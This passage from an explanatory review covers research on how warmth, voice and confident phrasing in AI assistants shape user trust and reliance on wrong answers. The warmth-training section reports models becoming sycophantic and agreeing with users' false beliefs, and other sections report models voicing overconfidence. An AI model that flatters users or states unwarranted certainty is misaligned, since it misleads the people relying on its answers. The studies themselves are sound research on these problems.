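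People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar explain this by what they call the negative machine heuristic, the belief that machines are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgments or detect emotions. The conversational style weakened this belief, which removed one reason to doubt the assistant. This explanation is less certain than the main result, because the researchers randomly assigned the style but could not do the same with the belief.

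They also tested ways to make people more careful. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had to click a button to check the answer before continuing, and some could choose whether to click it. The rest had no way to check.

The warning icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. When clicking was optional, nearly half did. Some of that difference may reflect who chose to click, since people who already doubted the assistant had more reason to check. Even if checking works perfectly, making it optional leaves more than half of users believing false claims, such as that ginger works better than chemotherapy.

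Every participant received false information, so the experiment cannot show whether a conversational style also makes people more willing to believe correct answers. Liao and Sundar measured what people believed, but not what they would do about their health.

### Agreeing with a warm chatbot's mistakes

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) ran the most direct test of reliance on wrong answers. They gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer. One question asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The correct answer was a tigress from Champawat, but the chatbot sometimes chose the mosquito, which kills by spreading disease rather than by eating people.

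Each participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones, and could search the web or ask another AI before choosing. The researchers paid a small bonus for correct answers. About half the participants used a neutral chatbot. The others used a warm one that gave the same answers with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!" The difference in warmth was moderate, since even the neutral version scored 4.78 out of 7 and the warm one scored 5.66.

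People were more likely to choose a wrong answer when the warm chatbot suggested it than when the neutral one did (p = 0.03). In the researchers' statistical model, warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreement. For example, someone who would accept 35% of the neutral chatbot's wrong answers would accept about 53% of the warm chatbot's. This estimate is very uncertain, and the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 68%.

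Yazan and colleagues emphasise the chatbot's wrong answers, but warmth had nearly the same estimated effect on right ones. The effect on right answers narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057), and the effect across all answers missed it too (p = 0.077). The small difference between p = 0.03 for wrong answers and p = 0.057 for right ones is not evidence that warmth works differently on mistakes. A simpler reading is that warmth moved people towards the chatbot's answer whether or not it was right, as one would expect from a cue unrelated to accuracy.

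Warmth did not significantly reduce the number of questions people got right, even when the chatbot was wrong. Even if people agreed with the warm chatbot's mistakes more often, their accuracy might not have fallen much, because each question had three wrong options and some of those who followed the chatbot might otherwise have chosen a different wrong answer. The study was also too small to detect modest changes in accuracy.

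Warmth did not change how often people checked the answers either. Checking depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for every question and 63 never did. People who already trusted chatbots were less likely to check other sources. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when explaining how they decided whether to trust it, and four counted it against the chatbot. Yazan and colleagues conclude that the influence is subconscious. That is possible, but people often don't mention influences they noticed, especially ones they think are silly.

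Yazan and colleagues cite two earlier experiments that agree with this result. In one, people found information more credible, and were worse at spotting inaccuracies, when they got it in a conversation rather than from static text such as a Wikipedia article. In the other, people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was objectively worse.

### Warmth and competence

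A friendly chatbot can also seem more capable, so it is hard to tell which impression people are responding to. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied warmth and competence separately. They told a Gemini model to show a minimal, medium or maximal level of each, which made nine versions. Fifty-eight people, most of them probably students, talked to all nine about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships, and rated each version on seven-point scales.

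| | Rise in trust | Rise in humanlikeness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal to maximal warmth | 0.60 | 1.31 |
| Minimal to maximal competence | 2.31 | No clear effect |

Warmth made the chatbot seem human, but competence had the largest effect on how trustworthy it seemed. This fits the ten-country study, in which humanlike cues did not change perceived competence or raise trust. Similarly, the 2002 Senate candidates' margins of victory were related to how competent they looked, but not how likable.

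Competence may look more important here partly because the least competent chatbot was so bad. Raising competence from minimal to medium added 1.97 points of trust, but going from medium to maximal added only 0.34. Raising warmth from minimal to medium added 0.54 points, and raising it further added almost nothing. If these results hold for real products, a company could lose some trust by making an assistant cold, but would gain little by making a friendly assistant gushing.

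Kadambi and colleagues gave another 57 people chatbots that differed in cognitive empathy (working out what someone thinks or feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling). Both made the chatbot seem more humanlike, but only cognitive empathy raised trust, by about half a point. An assistant that identifies why a user is worried about old rice may therefore earn more trust than one that says it is worried too.

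These are all ratings, so they do not show whether anyone relied on the chatbot. The participants also compared versions one after another, which probably made the differences more obvious than they would be to someone who uses only one assistant.

### Trusting less and giving more

Ratings of trust do not always predict what people do. *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight versions of a chatbot that asked for donations to an invented wildlife charity. Each version was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Each of 360 people in Britain and the European Union talked with one version for three minutes, then decided how much of a virtual €10 to give.

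People trusted the pessimistic versions 0.22 points less than the optimistic ones and rated them 0.37 points less competent. Yet people tended to give the pessimistic versions slightly more money. The difference was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05) and explained only about 1% of the variation in donations. Across all eight personalities, donations did not differ significantly.

The direction is still surprising, because people who trusted their chatbot more generally gave more. Each extra point of trust went with an extra €0.97, and each extra point of competence with €0.92. If those links had determined what people gave, the pessimistic versions would have raised less:

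0.22 × €0.97 + 0.37 × €0.92 = €0.55 less

If the extra giving was real, something else must have offset this. Genç and colleagues suggest that gloomy language can make people feel bad and so more willing to comply. But in their own data, participants who felt better after the conversation gave more, which does not fit this explanation well.

The experiment is poor evidence about whether people believe a chatbot's factual claims, because a person can doubt a fundraiser and still want to help the animals. But it does show a problem with using trust ratings to decide which presentations are safe. A company that tested only for trust would have approved the pessimistic chatbot, wrongly concluding that it had less influence.

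### Voice assistants and security

Trusting a voice assistant such as Alexa can also mean being comfortable with a microphone in the home. University of Kansas' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* reports on a survey of 277 users by Andrew Chen's team. Users who found their assistant more humanlike enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and were less inclined to stop using it. Enjoyment accounted for most of the link between humanlike qualities and perceived risk, and that link became stronger as enjoyment increased.

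Chen thinks that people who cannot inspect the technology judge an assistant's safety by how they feel about it. The survey results are consistent with that, but it is also possible that people who worry about the device recording them enjoy it less and find its voice less human as a result. An experiment that randomly assigned people to assistants with different voices could distinguish between these explanations.

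If Chen is right, a humanlike cue could do harm without making anyone believe a wrong answer. Someone might give a pleasant assistant their bank details while still doubting what it tells them.

### Why the results differ

The experiments that added humanlike cues to a system seem to disagree, but they measured different things.

| Subject of conversation | Cue | What the researchers measured | Change with the cue |
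| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health, careers, travel and cooking | Synthetic voice | Rated accuracy of answers | Higher |
| Health, careers, travel and cooking | Synthetic voice | Overall trustworthiness of the system | None found |
| Food | Name, casual style and warmth | Money sent to the AI | None found |
| False health claims | Conversational style | Credibility of the claims | Higher |
| Difficult quiz questions | Warmth | Agreement with wrong answers | Higher |

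The increases are mostly in how people treated particular answers, while the two null results concern the system as a whole. Perhaps a voice or a friendly style makes a claim easier to accept without changing what people think of the product. But two results don't fit this pattern. Warmth raised general trust in Kadambi and colleagues' study, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no increase across all the countries when they also asked whether the chatbot's information was correct, although a chat about favourite dishes contains few facts to believe.

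Perceived competence may explain more of the disagreement. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that humanlike design might raise trust more if it made a system seem more competent or more likely to share the user's goals, but the cues they tested did neither. The conversational style that Liao and Sundar tested made people less likely to think of the assistant as a machine that cannot make judgments, which is close to thinking it more capable.

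Studies of whether humanlike systems earn more trust are hard to compare because "humanlike" can mean several things. In *The Right Kind of Human-Like*, Ischen, Wang and Smit (2026) used responses from 373 people to separate humanlike appearance, capacities (such as thinking and feeling) and personality. Their measure of personality includes competence, warmth and morality. A scale that counts competence as humanlike will almost certainly show that humanlike systems earn more trust, but one that measures only whether a chatbot seems human or machine-like may not.

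Higher stakes could weaken or strengthen the effect of humanlike features on trust. *Faces of AI* (Kummer and Bick, 2025) predicts that these features will make people more engaged when little is at stake, as in shopping, but less trusting when the stakes are high, as in healthcare. The paper describes a planned experiment and reports no results. Existing health studies offer some evidence against the prediction. A conversational style made false medical claims more credible, and a voice had a stronger effect on answers about health than on most other subjects. But nobody in those experiments faced a real decision such as whether to have chemotherapy. A patient who did might pay more attention to the evidence, or might be frightened enough to want a reassuring voice.

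Few of these experiments examined reliance on wrong answers. Yazan and colleagues measured it directly, and Liao and Sundar measured belief in false claims, which comes close. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) also measured reliance in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, but they changed what people heard about language models, not the models themselves.

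In one experiment, 470 people watched a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or watched no video. Those who saw the companion version were more likely to think the models had abilities such as forming intentions and remembering things. Nine months later, 604 people took part in a repeat of the experiment and also looked up facts with a language model's help. Those who had seen the machine version were less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves.

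This suggests that a developer might make users more alert by explaining what the system is, without giving it a harsh voice. But this may only help with mistakes that people can spot. Close reading can reveal that an answer contradicts itself, but not that "Cooked rice keeps for ten days" is false.

The largest gap in this evidence is the effect of voices. The ten-country study, the study of false health claims and the quiz all used text. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues think a voice might have a stronger effect than the emojis and casual style they tested, because it adds another sense. Cohn and colleagues tested a voice, but not whether it made people believe mistakes. To find out whether Maya's voice is dangerous, researchers would need to give people both right and wrong answers, with some people hearing them in that voice and others reading them, and count how many right and wrong answers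 each group follows.

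## Whether confident phrasing tells people when to trust an answer

Maya's wording can help people decide which answers to follow only if she says "definitely" mostly when she is right and people take her words the way she means them. Researchers have tested both conditions.

### Measuring how sure a system sounds

Researchers can ask a system to state its confidence as a number, or they can sort its phrases by strength. For numbers, a common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers group answers with similar stated confidence and find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of answers that are right. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

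ECE = sum over groups of (answers in the group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

Suppose a system gives 50 answers at 90% confidence, of which 40 are right, and 50 answers at 60% confidence, of which 30 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 and 0 points, so its calibration error, the average gap, is 5 points.

Phrases don't come with a number. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, therefore used a simpler measure, the share of strongly worded answers that are wrong:

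overconfidence rate = p(incorrect | strong marker)

The vertical bar means "given". If a system uses strong wording in 400 of 1,000 answers, and 60 of those 400 are wrong, its overconfidence rate is 60 ÷ 400, or 15%, because the rate covers only strongly worded answers.

A low overconfidence rate does not prove that the wording is informative. A system that was right 95% of the time and always said "definitely" would have a rate of only 5%, but the word would not help users tell right answers from wrong ones. As with the assistant that was right 80% of the time, strong wording helps only if it is less common in wrong answers than in right ones. One way to check is to compare the overconfidence rate with the system's overall error rate.

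### Strong wording in five languages

Rathi and colleagues tested GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, all released in 2024, in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. The 7,494 multiple-choice questions covered many school and professional subjects. Because models' answers seldom indicate certainty unless the prompt asks for it, each prompt began with ten sample answers, five that sounded sure ("It's definitely D") and five that sounded unsure ("It might be B"). Paid online workers then rated GPT-4o's phrases for certainty from 1 to 7, and a rating of 6 or 7 counted as strong. Classifiers trained on those ratings sorted Llama's phrases.

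Across the five languages, 15.22% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong. The rate was lowest in English, at about 11%, and highest in Mandarin, at 18%. The rate was 39% for the larger Llama model and 49% for the smaller one. In English, the models' strongly worded answers compare with their overall performance as follows.

| Model | Wrong overall | Wrong when strongly worded |
| --- | --- | --- |
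| GPT-4o | 19.0% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.1, larger | 33.3% | 35.6% |
| Llama 3.1, smaller | 40.6% | 38.0% |

Strong wording from either Llama model was almost useless for judging whether an answer was correct. GPT-4o's strong wording looks more useful, but the comparison may make it seem better than it is. GPT-4o included a confidence phrase, as instructed, in only 29% of its English answers. The researchers dropped the rest when they analysed wording, so the remaining questions may have been easier. Among the answers they kept, GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate with strong phrases than with weaker ones.

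How confident GPT-4o sounded also depended on the language. In Mandarin, 80% of its confidence phrases were strong, compared with 42% in English. In Japanese, 59% were weak. Human speakers of these languages differ in similar ways. A user who switched between Mandarin and Japanese would see a large change in confidence, even though GPT-4o was about equally accurate in both.

### Answers with no marker at all

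To see how people respond to these phrases, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual speakers of English and French, 45 of English and German, and 45 of English and Japanese. Participants saw difficult geography questions, such as "What is the capital of Malawi?", and the beginning of an AI's reply, such as "It is most likely…". They then chose whether to use the AI's answer or look up the question later. They never saw the answer itself, so they had little besides the phrase to base their choice on. Each person did half the questions in English and half in their other language.

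On average, people relied on strongly worded replies 65% of the time. They relied even more on plain replies with no marker of confidence, such as "The answer is…". Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024, *Relying on the Unreliable*) had found a similar pattern in an English-only test with 25 people, who accepted close to 90% of both plain and strongly worded replies. When replies were hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

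Removing confident words may not make people trust an answer less, which is a problem for the suppression position. If a developer deletes "definitely" from "Cooked rice will definitely keep for ten days", people may trust the remaining statement at least as much. To make the wording less misleading, the developer would have to express doubt in the answers that warrant it.

Rathi and colleagues combined the two halves of their study into an estimate of "overreliance risk", which multiplies how often people rely on strong wording by how often such wording accompanies a wrong answer. For GPT-4o, this gives:

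English: 66.34% × 11.26% = 7.5%

Japanese: 78.91% × 14.85% = 11.7%

So out of 100 strongly worded answers, people would follow seven or eight wrong ones in English and about twelve in Japanese. The extra hedging in Japanese offers little protection, because the same people were more willing to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than in English.

The multiplication is valid only if people accept right and wrong answers equally often, which is a reasonable assumption when they have only the phrase to judge by. Someone who knows some geography would be better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But choosing "I'll look it up later" took participants no effort, and a busy person might not bother to look anything up.

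### Why models sound sure

Part of the explanation is the text that models learn from. The differences between Mandarin and Japanese suggest that models copy the habits of each language's writers. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* reports that use of confidence phrases also varies between subjects, so a model may sound sure about a subject because people who write about it usually do.

But training text does not seem to be the main source of strengtheners, words like "definitely". Zhou and colleagues compared early GPT and Llama models before and after preference training, in which developers train a model towards answers that people prefer. Before preference training, the models used more hedges than strengtheners, and afterwards they did the opposite.

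In one common form of preference training, people compare pairs of answers and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. The chatbot then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. When Zhou and colleagues tested one reward model on replies about capital cities, plain statements scored 4.03 on average, replies that explicitly expressed certainty scored 0.82, and hedged replies scored −1.86.

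The people whose choices shaped that reward model disliked doubt more than they liked emphasis. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the answers they chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Strengtheners such as "definitely" were also slightly less common in chosen answers (2.72%) than in rejected ones (2.95%). The differences are small, but they push models towards plain statements, which are also the answers people rely on most.

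The raters may have had good reason to reject hedged answers, which are often worse. In Zhou and colleagues' tests of nine models from 2023, 32% of hedged answers were right, compared with 53% of strongly worded ones. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) ruled out this explanation for reward models by comparing two copies of each answer, one with a random confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other with a random score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently preferred the more confident copy, even when the answer was bad.

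*One Bias After Another* (2026) argues that a good reward model should rank a direct right answer first, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a direct wrong answer last. All the reward models it tested still scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. They were also worse at identifying a right answer when it was hedged, with accuracy falling by 22.6% on average.

Leng and colleagues propose changing the reward so that bluffing no longer pays. One of their methods removes the confidence statement, scores the answer without it, and then adjusts that score:

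final reward = r + 2(r − a)(s − 0.5)

Here r is the score for the answer alone, a is a running average of recent scores, and s is the model's stated confidence from 0 to 1. If an answer scores one point above average, stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 to the reward, while stating 20% subtracts 0.6. If the answer scores one point below average, stating 90% subtracts 0.8 and stating 20% adds 0.6.

A related method retrains the reward model itself. After this training, a small Llama model's calibration error on maths problems was 6.44 points lower than after ordinary preference training, and its accuracy was 2.73 points higher. The formula's weakness is that r is the reward model's score for an answer, not a measure of whether the answer is true. If the reward model gives a high score to a polished but false answer about rice, the chatbot gets a higher reward for being confident about it.

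### Finding the switch for hedging

In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) looked inside a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to see what makes it hedge. They gave it short puzzles, such as one in which a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, but not the white one. The model should say that the pencil might be in the blue box when asked whether it is there.

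Where the evidence left the answer open like this, the model was wrongly certain 14% of the time when it answered in words, 27% when it could show doubt only by saying "I don't know", and 80% when it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5. This is another reason to be wary of confidence scores.

The researchers then searched for features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that they could strengthen or weaken. When they weakened the 20 features most closely tied to certainty, the model was still certain whenever it should have been. Its correct hedges fell from 99% of the test cases to none when they weakened the 20 features most closely tied to uncertainty. Certainty therefore seems to be this model's default, and it hedges only when a small group of features is active enough to override that default.

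Strengthening the uncertainty features corrected 32 of 34 answers in which the model had been wrongly certain. A developer could not simply do the same, because the researchers already knew which answers were wrong, and applying the change to every answer might add hedges to correct ones. The change also corrected only one of 241 numerical ratings. In these puzzles, the model can work out from the prompt that it lacks evidence, whereas with the rice question it may have learned a false fact and have no sign that anything is missing.

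### What hedges and confidence displays do

Early evidence suggested that hedges help people avoid mistakes. In an experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), people relied less on an AI's wrong answers when it said "I'm not sure, but…". The impersonal "There is uncertainty, but…" was less effective, which is a problem for proposals to ban AI systems from saying "I". People who saw the first-person hedges also got more medical questions right than people who saw no hedges. But they did no better than people without an AI, because the AI was wrong half the time.

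Villavicencio and colleagues' own experiment was less encouraging. They gave 192 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions, with answers from an AI that was again wrong on half of them. One group saw no sign of the AI's confidence. The others saw a bar showing uncertainty about the whole answer, a diagram showing it for each step of the reasoning, or red highlighting on individual words.

| Display | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Participants' accuracy |
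| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Reasoning steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Individual words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. Highlighting words made them agree with the AI more, by about six points, whether its answer was right or wrong. The diagram made people check less. Those who saw it opened a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group with no display, and searched the web less often.

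Some people may think a confidence display means the answer has already been checked. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users, and one took "very confident" to mean that the AI had double-checked its answer. Others thought a percentage gave the chance that the answer was right, the share of it that was accurate, or how much of it came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

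Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used the model's own uncertainty estimates without selecting the good ones, and such estimates are often overconfident. Their results are therefore evidence against the confidence displays that are easy to build now, but are weaker evidence about a display whose warnings usually appear on wrong answers.

A model's stated confidence can also make people too sure of themselves. In an experiment in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), one group answered questions before and after seeing a model's answers and its confidence in them. Their accuracy rose from 62.4% to 69.9%, but their confidence in their own answers rose more, from 68.5% to 84.5%, so they went from overestimating their accuracy by about 6 points to overestimating it by nearly 15.

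People can't use a model's stated confidence to identify bad answers if that confidence is nearly always high. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a study in which models asked to rate their explanations reported an average confidence of 94%, regardless of how good the explanations were. It also cites evidence that models are less likely to explain probabilities when a situation is more severe or the user sounds anxious. Someone worried about having eaten old rice might therefore get less information about the risk than someone who was just curious.

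### Longer answers

Length can also make an answer seem more credible. Steyvers and colleagues showed people answers in three lengths and asked how likely each was to be right. One model's long answers had a median of 115 words, and its short ones had 34. The third and briefest kind gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]."

People were most confident in the long answers, less confident in the short ones, and least confident in the single sentences. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with long answers and 0.57 with single sentences, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the difference between the two scores could be due to chance. People's lower confidence in single sentences also counts against the idea that a terse answer sounds more certain because it leaves out doubts, although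 even the shortest answers here included a statement of confidence.

The models' internal confidence contained useful information about their reliability that their ordinary explanations did not convey. It scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the explanations scored about 0.6 on the same scale.

*Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* (2025), an experiment with 308 people, found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. But people relied less on wrong answers when the system provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. A longer answer can help people notice a mistake if it contains a visible inconsistency. But if an answer claims that rice keeps for ten days and supports this with a fluent, consistent paragraph about refrigerators and bacteria, the added length only makes the mistake more convincing.

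### Whether experience corrects misplaced trust

If a colleague kept saying "definitely" and being wrong, most people would presumably stop taking the word seriously. The same could happen with an AI system, provided its users found out about the mistakes.

Zhou and colleagues tested this with a 50-round game. In each round, participants saw a trivia question and an answer from an AI called Marvin, decided whether to rely on it, and then learned whether they had chosen well. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and got nothing for choosing to look up the answer. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong.

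For one group, Marvin used confident phrases only when he was right and hedges only when he was wrong. Participants in this group made the right choice 97% of the time, even though the questions were too hard for most people to answer themselves. After about 20 rounds, they accepted 99% of confident answers and almost no hedged ones. This is the best evidence for matching wording to reliability, because it shows that people can quickly learn to use confident and hedged phrasing when it matches accuracy. But no real system's wording matches its accuracy that closely, and few users find out whether each answer was right.

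For another group, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds and then used his phrases perfectly for the remaining 30. Participants made the right choice in only 86% of those later rounds. A group that had instead seen five needless hedges recovered to 98%. Each group had only 25 people, so the exact figures are uncertain.

The people who had seen confident mistakes also started accepting slightly more of the hedged answers, but not enough to account for most of their later errors. They probably made most of those errors by rejecting confident answers that were now right. If so, Marvin's confident mistakes reduced his credibility, as they might a human adviser's, but they also led his users to ignore good answers.

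In Warren and colleagues' experiment, 5,151 people saw a single chatbot reply about gardening, maths or medicine, with or without a sign of the AI's confidence or sources. These signs had a small effect on how accurate and trustworthy the chatbot seemed. The effect disappeared once people learned whether the reply was right, but it did not reverse, so people don't seem to have judged a mistake more harshly when the chatbot had sounded sure. In the interviews, by contrast, a 17-year-old predicted that a confident mistake would make him "very mad" and that he would probably stop using AI.

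Outside experiments, people may discover too few mistakes to learn how far to trust strong wording. Suppose 15 of 100 strongly worded answers are wrong, about the rate for GPT-4o, and a user discovers one mistake in five. The user then knows of three mistakes, so strongly worded answers seem to be right 97% of the time when the true figure is 85%. Even someone who learned perfectly from experience would trust them too much. Some mistakes are also hard to discover. Someone wrongly told that nine-day-old rice is safe may eat it and feel fine, or may fall ill and blame something else.

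Biswas and Lin found that users in real conversations asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of their replies to checkable claims. Users checked slightly more often after hedged answers. The records don't show whether people looked something up elsewhere, though most of the 1,000 American AI users Warren and colleagues surveyed said they check answers at least some of the time.

Users also question some kinds of answers much more than others. Among longer conversations, users checked and disagreed with the assistant unusually often in 14.0% of those about technical problems, compared with 5.2% of those about writing. A likely reason is that a crash makes a programming mistake obvious. People may therefore learn from experience when to doubt an assistant's code, but not when to doubt its advice about food.

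The overconfidence rates in these studies come from models released by 2024, and newer models make fewer mistakes. That should lower the rates, but it would also make it harder for users to learn from mistakes. If only 2 of 100 strongly worded answers were wrong and a user still found one mistake in five, they would find one mistake in every 250 such answers, and by then they might have stopped checking.

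Knowing when to trust a system is harder still when it acts on a user's behalf. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* says that such a system must repeatedly decide whether to act, look for more evidence or ask for help, and argues that the usual calibration measures miss failures in these decisions. A system booking a holiday might be too sure that it has understood the dates to ask about them. The user would see a confirmed booking, with no "definitely" or "I think" to show where the system had guessed.

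## What is gained and lost when the cues are removed

Most of the experiments so far changed how an answer sounded and kept its content the same. But training a model to sound friendlier may also make its answers less accurate. If so, removing the warmth would make the system more accurate, which is a separate benefit from making people trust it less.

### Training models to be warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this at the Oxford Internet Institute in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style without changing the facts. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), GPT-4o had to express empathy, offer reassurance and write as if to a trusted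 friend, but it could not use emojis or make the replies much longer.

The researchers then trained five models on the rewritten conversations: GPT-4o, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and two sizes of Llama. They asked each original model and its warm version the same questions, all with checkable answers.

| Subject of the questions | Rise in wrong answers after warmth training (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
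| Medicine | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |

Error rates rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points, from original rates between 4% and 35%. The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which probably describes the worst combinations of model and question.

The warm models did even worse when the user had already suggested a wrong answer, for example by asking for the capital of France and adding that it was probably London. Their error rate was then 11 percentage points higher than that of the originals, and they were about 40% more likely to agree with a user's false belief. The Oxford Internet Institute's own summary of the paper (2026) gives the example of someone asking whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warm one might reply that "it's fascinating how it can sometimes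 provide relief!"

The gap between the warm and original models also grew, from 7.43 points to 11.9, when the user's message expressed sadness. Anger and happiness made no clear difference.

### Was warmth the cause?

Any retraining can damage a model, so Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. This suggests that warmth caused the warm models' additional errors, although the two styles may have differed in other ways.

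The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smaller Llama lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. A company that ran only these tests might release a warm model without noticing that it had become less reliable in conversation.

Telling a model to be warm had a smaller and less consistent effect than retraining it, but still raised errors by up to 14 points in Qwen and 12 in the larger Llama when users expressed false beliefs.

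One possible explanation is that people often soften the truth to be kind. If warmth and agreement often appear together in the text that models learn from, training a model to write more warmly may also make it agree more. Human raters may add to the problem by preferring a kind answer to a correct one. The experiment did not test either explanation.

The five models date from 2024, and large companies may use more careful methods. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher suggest rewarding models for warmth and accuracy together, or training them on examples of kind disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies. Nobody yet knows how well either method would work. Without such methods, a friendly model may be less likely to tell someone to throw old rice away.

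These results apply when developers train or instruct the model itself to adopt a certain manner. A synthetic voice or on-screen face that presents a finished answer cannot change its words. Removing Maya's voice would therefore not correct her claim about rice, but training her to be less warm might. Developers could perhaps avoid the problem by generating a plain answer first and then making it friendlier, much as GPT-4o did with the training conversations. The study did not test whether a product built this way would stay accurate.

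Warmth can also make a system give more wrong answers and make people more likely to accept them. In the quiz run by Yazan and colleagues, the warm chatbot gave the same answers as the neutral one, but people agreed with more of its mistakes. Suppose a plain system gets 20 of 100 answers wrong and a user follows 35% of those mistakes, or seven. If a warm version gets 27 wrong and the user follows 53% of them, that makes about 14, so two moderate effects together double the number of mistakes the user follows. This is only a rough illustration, because the two studies used different questions.

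### What lower trust costs

Removing a cue can also make people less accurate, because they may ignore an AI that knows more than they do. If f is the share of answers a person follows, a is the AI's accuracy and u is the person's accuracy when working alone, then:

accuracy = f × a + (1 − f) × u

If people are right 65% of the time on their own and follow 70% of the answers from an AI that is right 85% of the time, their accuracy is 0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 65%, or 79%. The table shows what happens if a pleasant voice persuades them to follow 90% instead.

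| AI's accuracy | Accuracy when people follow 70% | Accuracy when people follow 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 85% | 79% | 83% |
| 50% | 54.5% | 51.5% |

A voice that people trust leads them to follow more of an AI's answers, whether or not those answers are right. This helps whenever the AI is more accurate than the person. The same voice could therefore improve someone's decisions about tax law and worsen their decisions about their own job, which they may know better than the AI. As AI systems improve, people lose more when trust cues are removed.

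Yazan and colleagues' quiz fits this pattern. Their chatbot was right half the time. Participants who trusted chatbots more did better on the questions the chatbot got right and worse on those it got wrong, and trust had no clear effect overall.

People gain more by choosing which answers to follow. Out of 100 questions, the better AI gets 85 right and 15 wrong. Someone who follows 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones gets 76.5 questions right by following it. They reject 8.5 right answers and 9 wrong ones, and answer 65% of those 17.5 questions correctly on their own, which adds about 11.4. Their accuracy is about 88%, compared with 83% for someone who follows 90% of all the AI's answers.

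The 88% figure applies if people's own accuracy is the same whether the AI is right or wrong. But questions the AI gets wrong may also be hard for people. If people would get only 30% of those questions right on their own, and about 71% of the others, the 88% falls to about 85%. The figures in the table stay the same because the people in it reject answers at random.

Warmth training can cancel the gain from greater trust. If it lowered the better AI's accuracy by 7.4 points, to 77.6%, people who followed 90% of its answers would be right 76.3% of the time, compared with 79% if they had followed 70% of its answers before the training. With these figures, a loss of more than about 4.4 points would wipe out the benefit.

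All these sums treat every mistake as equally bad, which would be wrong for questions such as drug doses.

### Good advice that people ignore

Underreliance is easy to find in medicine. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 trial, doctors who could use a language model had a median score of 76% on written cases, against 74% for doctors who used their ordinary resources, a difference that could easily have been chance. But *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* points out that the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had the model therefore gained little from it, even though it was better at the task than they were.

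A well-calibrated signal does not always solve this. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a study in which researchers gave radiologists AI estimates of how likely a diagnosis was and told them the estimates were well calibrated. Many still overrode confident predictions with less accurate judgments of their own. Supporters of matching cues to reliability have to account for users who ignore accurate signals.

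Clinicians can ignore good AI advice and follow bad AI advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), an AI gave clinicians treatment plans to consider for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When the suggestions were good, the share of clinicians who chose one rose from 29.7% to 57.2%, so more than four in ten still chose something else. When the suggestions were poor, the share rose from 1.8% to 17.8%. The two increases did not differ significantly.

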